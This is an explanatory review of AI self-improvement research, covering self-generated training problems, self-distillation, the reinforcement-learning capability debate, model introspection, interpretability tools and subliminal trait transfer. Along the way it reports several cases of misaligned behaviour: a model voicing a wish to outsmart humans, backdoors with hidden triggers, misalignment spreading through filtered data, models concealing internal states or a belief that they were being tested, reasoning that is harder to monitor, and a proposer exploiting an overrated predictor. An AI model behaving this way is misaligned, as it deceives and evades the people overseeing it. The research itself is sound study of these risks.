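With Qwen2.5-7B-Coder as the base model, the average of the programming and mathematics scores rose from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written questions. Mathematics improved more than programming, from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the practice problems were about code. Some of the tests are very small. One mathematics competition has 30 questions, so a rise from 6.7% to 20.0% is four more correct answers. Larger models gained more, with 5.7 points at 3 billion weights and 13.2 at 14 billion, and the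 smallest model seemed to level off on the kinds of problems it practised. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written questions.

"Zero data" here means no examples from people after pretraining. The base model had already learned Python and mathematics from human writing, and the interpreter supplied every correct answer.

The rewards covered only the format of the output, the difficulty of the problems and the correctness of the answers. While inventing a problem, the Llama model once wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One odd passage is weak evidence of a dangerous goal, but nothing in the training would have discouraged such a goal.

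Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had a model invent problems without an interpreter to check the answers. Two copies of a base model take different roles. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, meaning the answer that training treats as correct. If *p* is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

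1 − 2 · |*p* − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Solver then trains on questions for which three to seven of its ten answers agreed, and earns a reward for matching the label.

In the main results, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9 after three rounds, a gain of 7.3 points, though the paper's text gives the gain as 6.5. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 48.6 to 53.7. Training on questions from an untrained Challenger produced 3.5 of those 5.1 points, so most of the larger model's gain came from practice on self-written questions and did not require training the Challenger.

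The labels became less accurate with each round. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, 79% of the labels were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The figures were lower with Gemini as the judge. Huang and colleagues also tested a version in which a single model played both roles.

| Round | Two models: mathematics average | Two models: correct labels | One model: mathematics average | One model: correct labels |
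|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Incorrect labels don't fully explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while one with 4 billion weights was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that model collapse also contributed.

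Surprisingly, a model can improve even when half its labels are wrong. Training the 4-billion-parameter model on questions with human labels gave an average score of 50.6, only 0.6 points more than R-Zero. If correct labels add so little, much of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had.

### The same model with and without extra context

In STaR, a model that had seen the answer produced reasoning for a model that had not. Self-distillation turns this idea into a general training method. Let *x* be the request, *f* the extra context, and *y* an answer made up of tokens. At each position *t*, the same weights give two sets of probabilities for the next token:

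*S*ₜ, the student's, given *x* and the answer so far

*T*ₜ, the teacher's, given *x*, *f* and the answer so far.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = sum over all tokens of *P*(token) · ln(*P*(token) / *Q*(token)).

It is zero when they are identical. There are two forms of self-distillation, which differ in who writes the practice answers:

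on-policy loss = average, over answers written by the student, of the sum over *t* of KL(*S*ₜ ‖ *T*ₜ)

off-policy loss = average, over answers written by the teacher, of the sum over *t* of KL(*T*ₜ ‖ *S*ₜ).

In the on-policy form, the student writes an answer without the extra context, and the teacher, which has the context, gives its own probabilities at every token of that answer. In the off-policy form, the teacher writes an answer with the context, and the student learns to produce the same answer without the context. The on-policy form therefore corrects mistakes the student makes, whereas the teacher's answers may never reach the situations in which the student goes wrong.

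Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a simple example. A user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model writes range(1, n + 1). The feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student had given "+ 1" a probability of 90% and a closing bracket 10%, while the teacher, having read the feedback, gives them 20% and 80%. The on-policy loss at this position is

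0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ 1.15.

Where student and teacher agree, the loss is close to zero, so training changes the faulty part and leaves most of the rest alone.

The procedure treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update. Otherwise, it could also lower the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback. But the teacher and student share weights, so improving the student can also improve the teacher. When this happens repeatedly, the method is recursive self-distillation.

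In practice, researchers vary the formulas. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had the student write the answers but got the best results with the KL direction of the off-policy formula. Hübotter and colleagues used a symmetric measure of the difference. Both groups usually let the teacher's weights lag behind the student's to keep training stable.

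### What self-distillation has achieved

Hübotter and colleagues compared self-distillation with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples several attempts at a problem and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, equal to the attempt's reward minus the group's average. If all the attempts fail, the credit is zero and the model learns nothing. Self-distillation can still learn from an error message in that case, and it can give particular tokens negative credit.

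On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems, GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score from 27.9% to 41.2%, while self-distillation raised it to 48.8%. Self-distillation matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Training used a random half of each problem's tests, and the final score used all of them, so the results reflect how well the model learned to solve these problems from partial feedback more than how well it would do on new ones.

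The teacher's context contained error messages and, where the student had already solved a problem, one of its own solutions. With both, the untrained teacher scored 42.5%, and the student trained from it surpassed it, reaching 48.3%. Most of the student's gain did not depend on the teacher improving. In a separate comparison, a teacher with frozen weights produced a best score of 48.8%. Making the process recursive by updating the teacher slowly raised the best score to 50.6%. The simplest recursive method, copying the student into the teacher after every update, lost most of the gain, producing only 36.1% before training broke down.

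The method can also work on problems that the model almost never solves. Hübotter and colleagues chose programming problems on which the base model had less than a 3% chance of producing a correct solution in 64 attempts. They trained the model on one problem at a time, with error messages as feedback, and it found solutions in about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed.

Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations as the extra context. On a test of software commands, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the tasks alone and all of them after seeing a suitable demonstration for each. The student then learned to do the tasks without demonstrations. To test how well a model learns new facts, they used articles about natural disasters in 2025, which were not in the model's pretraining. After self-distillation, the model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with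 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions that required the facts only indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%. A single model also learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones.

Both methods need a model that can make good use of the extra context. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion weights did worse with their method than with ordinary fine-tuning, but a model with 7 billion did four points better and one with 14 billion did seven points better. Hübotter and colleagues likewise found that a model with 1.5 billion weights learned less from self-distillation than from GRPO.

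A student can also pick up habits that make sense only for the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues' student models sometimes began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. The researchers suppressed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss. A teacher that has seen a hint writes shorter and more direct answers, and Chen and colleagues cite a study in which the student learned mostly this style, which sometimes destabilised training. More seriously, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* that even a harmless cue can lead a safe model to comply with harmful requests after many rounds of self-distillation.

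### New abilities or more reliable ones?

The small difference between R-Zero's labels and human labels raises the question of what reinforcement learning adds to a model. Researchers study it with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then for that problem

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Its average pass@1 is 5.5% and its average pass@256 is about 96%. If training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% while pass@256 falls to 50%. The model is now much more likely to succeed on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve B.

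Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at small *k*, but the base models overtook them as *k* rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The base model also already gave a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school mathematics questions it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25. By contrast, a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every *k*, which suggests that it had learned something new.

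The pattern still appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper calls this result decisive, which is too strong for one training run and a difference of about three points.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but explain it differently. A small increase in *p* raises pass@*k* by *k* · (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ times that increase. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already almost 1, so further practice on that problem can hardly raise it. But the practice can still make the model's answers more alike, so that it loses rarer solutions to other problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of problems. After the fifth pass, pass@1 on two other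 benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

They then trained only on problems for which all eight attempts had failed. On difficult benchmarks, this raised pass@256 above the base model's level. Training can do this without a single success because it penalises the model's usual wrong answers, which makes other answers more likely. Standard training also enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The overall decline that Yue and colleagues measured can therefore hide gains on some problems.

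*ProRL* reports that prolonged reinforcement learning found strategies that the base model missed even with extensive sampling. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the gains continued on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike the training data, and levelled off on others. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's improvement stalled or began to reverse after thousands of steps.

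Results for agents also suggest that training can produce new abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained agents to answer questions that require research. Their scores rose however many attempts they were allowed, and the trained agent solved some prompts that the base model had failed 16 times. But 16 failures are not very strong evidence of inability, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail 16 times in a row in 44% of cases.

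Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem with any number of attempts. But a language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof by chance, and hardly anything could count as new. Yue and colleagues recognise this problem and use practical numbers of attempts, but then whether an ability counts as new depends on how many attempts are allowed.

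When models are trained in successive rounds on data they generate, what they can learn in each round depends on how many attempts the developer samples. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. A developer who samples eight attempts will almost never see the solution, so training cannot reinforce it. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to one in eight, the next round can reinforce it. Greater reliability can therefore help models learn to solve harder problems, provided that training has not eliminated the rare solutions on which later rounds depend.

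### Model-generated data in open models

Leading developers already use model-generated data on a large scale. In 2024, Microsoft reported that synthetic data made up 40% of the pretraining mixture of its open model Phi-4, and that web pages rewritten by models made up another 15%. That year, Nvidia said that models had generated more than 98% of the data it used to align Nemotron-4 340B. The shares are not directly comparable, because pretraining uses far more text than later stages such as alignment.

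DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, used its own outputs much as STaR did. DeepSeek trained a model by reinforcement learning, sampled about 600,000 worked solutions from it, chosen mostly for their correct answers, and used them to train the final model. It then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on the same solutions, including the distilled model that Yue and colleagues tested. Developers now train further models on open data from such work, as in Athanor, where a stronger model's reasoning made up most of the public data in the agents' first mixtures. According to *LongZero*, developers usually also fine-tune models on synthetic data to teach them to handle long documents.

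Developers' use of generated text for training differs from the closed loops that lead to model collapse, because developers mix the text with human data, discard many bad outputs, and often take the text from a stronger model. A rising share of generated data therefore does not show that models are improving without outside help.

### Fields with no verifier

The gains in AlphaZero, STaR, Absolute Zero and the programming experiments by Hübotter and colleagues depended on game results, answer keys or working code. Shenfeld and colleagues did not need a verifier, but they supplied demonstrations and articles containing knowledge that the model lacked. Self-rewarding models and R-Zero had neither a verifier nor new outside knowledge after they started, and the evidence for them covers only two or three rounds of improvement. Chen and colleagues also find that, across the wider literature,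 self-improvement is strongest with formal checks and weakest when a model relies on its own assessment.

A verifier does not guarantee steady progress. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Lin in which models practised programming with a reliable pass-or-fail reward. The models' accuracy rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, and common methods of limiting changes to the weights did not prevent the collapse.

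Skills learned with a verifier may carry over to fields without one. R-Zero trained Qwen3-4B-Base only on mathematics, yet the model's average on three tests of general reasoning rose from 26.3 to 31.2. But those tests have answer keys too, so they are weak evidence about advice, judgement or good writing. In Hübotter and colleagues' experiment, training on programming lowered Qwen3-8B's creative-writing score from 13.7 to 11.1, and GRPO lowered it slightly more.

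When no program can check an answer, a model can use search to bring in outside information. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions and another answers them with a search tool. The paper reports that this matches or outperforms search agents trained on human questions. Earlier methods without training data often did poorly on open-ended factual questions. Search helps when the answer is in a document, but not when people disagree about what a good answer would be.

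When answers can't be checked automatically, developers can use human demonstrations, human ratings or a model as judge. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model assesses answers against written principles. Chen and colleagues note that a judge's competence limits what a model can learn from it. Alignment mostly has to be taught in these ways too, because no program can check it the way tests check code.

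## Experiments on what models know about themselves and their training

A model can invent problems, grade answers and write a successor's training data without knowing how any of this will change a network. A system that understood itself could describe its own states and habits, predict what a round of training would do, and interpret a network's internal workings directly. Researchers have tested all these abilities, mostly in separate experiments with different models.

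### Describing learned habits

A model can sometimes describe a habit it learned in training, even when the training data never described it. For *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on economic decisions in which the answer was always the riskier option. No example stated this pattern, but when the researchers asked the model about its attitude to risk, it described itself as bold. Another model, trained on insecure code, wrote, "The code I write is insecure."

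Such answers could help a developer find a habit that nobody had thought to test for. But the models' self-knowledge had gaps. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. They could sometimes report having a backdoor but usually could not state the trigger. A model that can report that it takes risks may also be unable to identify the training examples that caused this.

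A correct self-description does not even require the model to inspect itself. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspection:

- *Accuracy.* The description is true.
- *Grounding.* If the model's internal state had been different, the description would have been different too. A model that calls itself a transformer only because training taught it the phrase does not meet this condition.
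- *Internality.* The state affects the description inside the network. The model does not work it out by reading what it has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation.* The network registers that it is in the state before it reports it.

The last condition excludes answers that a model gives without recognising anything about its own state. For example, if someone stimulates a network so that it tends to say "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then says "love" because of the stimulation. The risk-taking model might be a similar case, since training that pushed it towards bold choices may also have pushed it towards the word "bold".

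### Planted concepts

Lindsey tested whether Claude models could notice a change that the experimenter had made inside them. The test needs a vector, a list of numbers, that represents a concept. For bread, it is

activations after "Tell me about bread" − average activations after the same request about other words.

Experimenters told the model that they might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, they added a vector representing a concept to the activations at one layer while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought, identified the concept, and reported the thought before using the word for it, since it could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own text.

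With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models raised no false alarms. Injecting the vectors did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain the result. Some failures were odd. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

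Opus 4.1 rarely noticed an injection unless the prompt had told it what to look for. When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

The absence of false alarms in 100 trials does not rule out a rate high enough to cause problems in practice. If the true rate were 3%, 100 trials would produce no false alarms about one time in 20. Suppose a developer used such reports to monitor 10,000 conversations, and something had altered the model's state in 100 of them. With a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, the developer would get 20 correct alarms and 297 false ones.

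Follow-up work suggests that a model can detect an injected concept internally but deny it in its answers. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model normally denied any injection. The researchers then used a logit lens, which converts the activations of a middle layer into guesses at the next word, and found clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When they gave the model a document with arguments that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

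The document also helped the model identify which of nine concepts the researchers had planted. The model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would give about 3.2 bits, so the answers were well above chance but far from reliable.

Detection also depends on the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) divided 500 concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. A linear formula applied to the concept vectors explained 44% of the variation. Lindsey found that Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". A single detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a model would notice a change that nobody had chosen for the test.

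Models may also use some of this information without being asked to introspect. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into a model's answer and then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. If Lindsey had also added a vector representing "bread" to the model's activations before that answer, the model said the word was intentional. It seems to have used its earlier internal state, and not just the text, to judge whether the word was its own.

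Noticing a concept is very different from understanding the process that produced it. The hypothetical model that repaired its own addition had to know how its network carries a digit. Lindsey notes that real models can describe their own calculations inaccurately. They may also be making up the details they add about their planted thoughts, such as that one feels intense.

### Predicting what a change will do

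*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* tests whether a language model can forecast the result of a training experiment. It describes LM2LM, a method for teaching a model to suggest better ways of training other models. The gain from a suggestion is

gain = loss with the standard training recipe − loss with the changed recipe.

Measuring this gain is expensive. One run, which trains a model with 486 million weights on 8 billion tokens, takes about 45 hours of computing on an Nvidia B200 chip. Reinforcement learning might need feedback on 25,600 suggestions, which at that rate would cost more than $16 million. LM2LM therefore predicts most of the results:

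1. A model called the proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads a description of a small language model, its training recipe and some earlier results. It suggests a change to the architecture, the training objective or the optimizer.
2. GPT-6 Sol reads records of real experiments and predicts the gain. Its own weights never change.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the proposer more likely to suggest changes with a high predicted gain. It also rewards variety and penalises repeats.
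4. At three points during training, GPT-6 Astra turns some of the highest-rated suggestions into code and runs them. The measured gains join the records that GPT-6 Sol reads.

The method started with 100 real experiments and added 100 more along the way. The researchers then ran the trained proposer's suggestions on tasks it had not seen. The results for models that generate one token at a time were as follows, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte of text.

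| Proposer | Average gain | Suggestions that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, shown 300 experiments | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol, shown 300 experiments | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

The trained proposer also did best on diffusion language models, which fill in many words at once and refine them in steps. The whole procedure, including the reinforcement learning, cost about $56,100.

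The predictions behind this result were only moderately accurate. Given two suggestions for the same task, GPT-6 Sol picked the better one 61 to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among four suggestions, it therefore ordered about four of the six possible pairs correctly, compared with three by chance. This accuracy was enough to produce the result because reinforcement learning repeats a weak signal over thousands of suggestions.

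In a comparison run without new real experiments, the predictor, GPT-6 Sol, kept its original 100 records throughout. Its accuracy on pairs fell from 72% to 37%, which is worse than chance, because the proposer had learned to make suggestions that the predictor overrated. For example, the predictor expected a change to the optimizer in NanoChat, a small open-source language model, to score between +0.7 and +1.25 on a scaled measure of gain, but the real result was −1.46. The share of NanoChat suggestions with this change rose from 30% to 79% in the comparison run. In the full method, a real experiment revealed the error, and the share fell to 8%.

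When the researchers ran real experiments on randomly chosen suggestions instead of the highest-rated ones, the final gain fell from 17.1 to 10.8. Testing the highest-rated suggestions was better at catching the mistakes that training was about to reinforce.

This kind of prediction is only partial understanding. GPT-6 Sol can learn from its records that a change tends to help without knowing what the change does inside the network, so it can easily miss where a pattern stops holding. By contrast, the theorem about Lion gives the limit on each weight for any network that meets its assumptions, including ones nobody has trained yet. The forecasts also cover only the loss, so the predictor would still rate a change highly if it lowered the loss but made the finished model more likely to flatter its users.

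Some evidence suggests that the proposer learned more than a list of past successes. The researchers repeated the training without any experiments on the Qwen3 family of models, then tested the proposer on that family. Its suggestions gained 53.7 on average. GPT-6 Sol gained 20.2 unaided and 21.6 when it could read the records from other families, so the records alone hardly helped. But the proposer had still learned about small models trained from scratch, and it did not have to predict how training would change the proposer itself, which would be a much harder test.

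### Reading what fine-tuning changed

A system that can see inside a network can study its internal workings as well as its behaviour. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested how much seeing inside a model helps an AI agent work out what the model had been taught. They used 33 fine-tuned models, built on networks with 1 to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and some had learned to give dangerous advice. Others played a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had come to favour cats after training on lists of numbers.

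The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they computed

difference = average activation in the fine-tuned model − average activation in the original.

The differences reflected the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers converted the differences into words, the cat model's list included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". They also added an enlarged copy of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. This turned a joke about a barista into one about a cosy cat coffee, and made a model that had learned false facts about baking start to write about cake.

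An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to say what the fine-tuning was for. It could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Other agents could send prompts but did not receive the results.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Identified the broad aim | Identified specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
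| Prompts only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent that saw the differences and sent no prompts did far better than the one that sent 50. A developer's own system would normally have both versions of a model, so it could make the same comparison after every round of training.

The method works best on a kind of training that developers seldom use for a general model. Broad training for chat left little or no trace, and training for a specialist field left weaker traces. Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces. One ordinary example for every ten special ones weakened them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, none of the agents could reliably identify the aim of the training. The strong traces probably came from overfitting, in which the network learned to keep one subject active all the time because every example concerned it.

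GPT-5 was also examining models other than itself, several of them very small. The experiment shows that one AI system can partly reconstruct what training did to another. It does not test whether a model could do this for its own latest update, or predict the update's effects in advance.

### Translating activity into text

In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely, after mixed results. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving more manageable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

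One of these tools is a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation into a description in words. The second turns the description back into an activation:

original activation → description → reconstructed activation.

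Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction close to the original activation. A vague description gives the second copy too little information to reconstruct it, so descriptions have to include much of what the activation contained.

Nothing in this training requires the words to have their ordinary meaning, so two copies could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

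Both parts begin as copies of the model, so in a limited sense the model has learned to describe its own internal representations, though only those present at one moment. A description that mentions the model's suspicion that it is being tested can help an auditor interpret its good behaviour, but does not identify the training that produced the suspicion or the weights an engineer would have to change to remove it.

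Lindsey's reasons for the shift also matter for self-reports. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, what they write about their own thinking becomes a worse record of it, both for developers and for any later model that learns from that text.

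### Could self-understanding become a main source of gains?

These abilities may look weak because people still do most interpretability work. A large network has too many neurons for people to study one by one, but thousands of AI agents could study them in parallel. Cammarata proposes experiments of this kind on neurons and circuits "at agentic scale". If the agents understood the circuits well enough, they could improve the model without searching blindly.

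An important question is whether neurons can be understood individually. The best-known evidence that they can't was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks put unrelated ideas in the same neuron when they run out of room. Cammarata's new interpretation is that the neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

Two studies from November 2026 support part of this view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents to describe neurons in language models. From tests that included predicting when a neuron fires, they concluded that neurons are predictable and have concise descriptions. Tigges and Cammarata both work at Goodfire, so results from a second group are useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at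 what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

Readable neurons can still be hard to edit. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An engineer who altered it to change the model's answers about software might also damage its answers about the Bible. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so the edit might not even work.

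Other researchers doubt that the new results show much yet. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton and Cammarata may partly be measuring different things, since a network whose neurons all have labels can still be hard to explain as a whole.

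To become a main source of gains, self-understanding would also have to be cheaper than trial and error. Cheap agents help both approaches, because they could either study neurons or run more training experiments. LM2LM suggests where knowledge of mechanisms might help. Its predictor ranked pairs correctly less than 70% of the time and needed expensive real runs to stay useful. Studying the network's interior could save a great deal of computing if it raised that figure substantially or showed early on that a whole class of changes was hopeless. The search would still choose changes by their measured results, but with fewer wasted attempts.

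Minder and colleagues made a small improvement of the kind that a self-editing system would look for. They found the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted a network's activations, then set the activations along that direction back to their original values. This improved predictions of ordinary text in two of three models and worsened predictions of the fine-tuning data in all three. The researchers had found a side effect of fine-tuning by examining the network, and they reduced it without further training.

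However, this edit repaired some damage from the fine-tuning but gave the models no new ability. Adding ordinary text to the training data prevented most of the same shift. A developer could have found that remedy by trial and error, though here the diagnosis helped the researchers choose it.

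## Experiments on traits passed through successive generations

One model that Minder and colleagues examined had come to favour cats after training on lists of numbers. Researchers use the term subliminal learning for cases like this, in which a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data whose content is unrelated to the trait. If each model supplies training data for the next, a trait might pass through many generations this way without anyone finding it in the data.

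### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described the effect. *Nature* published their full paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. The main experiment ran as follows:

1. The researchers gave a teacher model a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. It told the teacher that it loved owls.
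2. The teacher continued sequences of numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
3. A filter discarded every answer that was not purely numbers in a strict format.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a student on the remaining sequences. The student began as the same model as the teacher, without the owl prompt.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

With GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student, the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12% of the time.

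Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but the student still gave harmful answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked aligned. A student trained on this reasoning also became misaligned. This version is closer to ordinary practice, since developers often fine-tune models on correct solutions from earlier models.

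The researchers read many examples and found no sign of the traits. Language models asked to classify the data could not reliably detect them either. The signal seems to be specific to a model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to a student based on the same model but not to one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

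A theorem helps to explain why a shared origin matters. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. For example, suppose a network has only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 1, and its preference for owls depends on *a*. Training raises the teacher's *a* to 1.1, which gives it a preference for owls. On an unrelated input, the network's output is 3*a* + 2*b*, so the teacher gives 5.3 and the student 5.

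Gradient descent reduces the difference by moving each of the student's weights in proportion to its effect on the output. With a loss of half the squared difference and a step size of 0.01, the student's *a* rises to 1.009 and its *b* to 1.006. The student now has a slightly stronger preference for owls, although the input had nothing to do with owls. In a network with a different origin, the weights that affect this output might have no connection with owls, in which case copying the teacher's number would not strengthen the preference.

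The theorem covers a single small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many larger ones. It also does not directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its prompt, because the two have identical weights. But Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in a very different kind of network, a small image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on pictures of digits or on the teacher's outputs for the ten digit classes.

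### An artefact of cheap fine-tuning?

Most experiments with open models used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Full fine-tuning adjusts all 16 million numbers in a 4,000-by-4,000 table of weights. LoRA with a rank of 8 trains two smaller tables, one 4,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,000, which together contain 64,000 numbers, and adds a multiple of their product to the original table. A higher rank allows more complicated corrections.

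Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning depends heavily on the LoRA rank. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves was 8.9% before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, it was 21% at rank 8, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256. Cats transferred best at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, while dolphins did not transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

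The learned preference also depended on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers had trained with Qwen's standard prompt, which states that the model is Qwen. When the researchers removed that prompt for the test, the figure dropped to 13%. Another student, trained with a prompt stating that it was ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers under that prompt and in 1% under Qwen's. Much of the preference was tied to the name itself, since applying the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles.

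Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way to pass on a trait. Africa and Mani (2026) tried to include it in their experiments for *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* but left it out because they could not induce it reliably across models and datasets.

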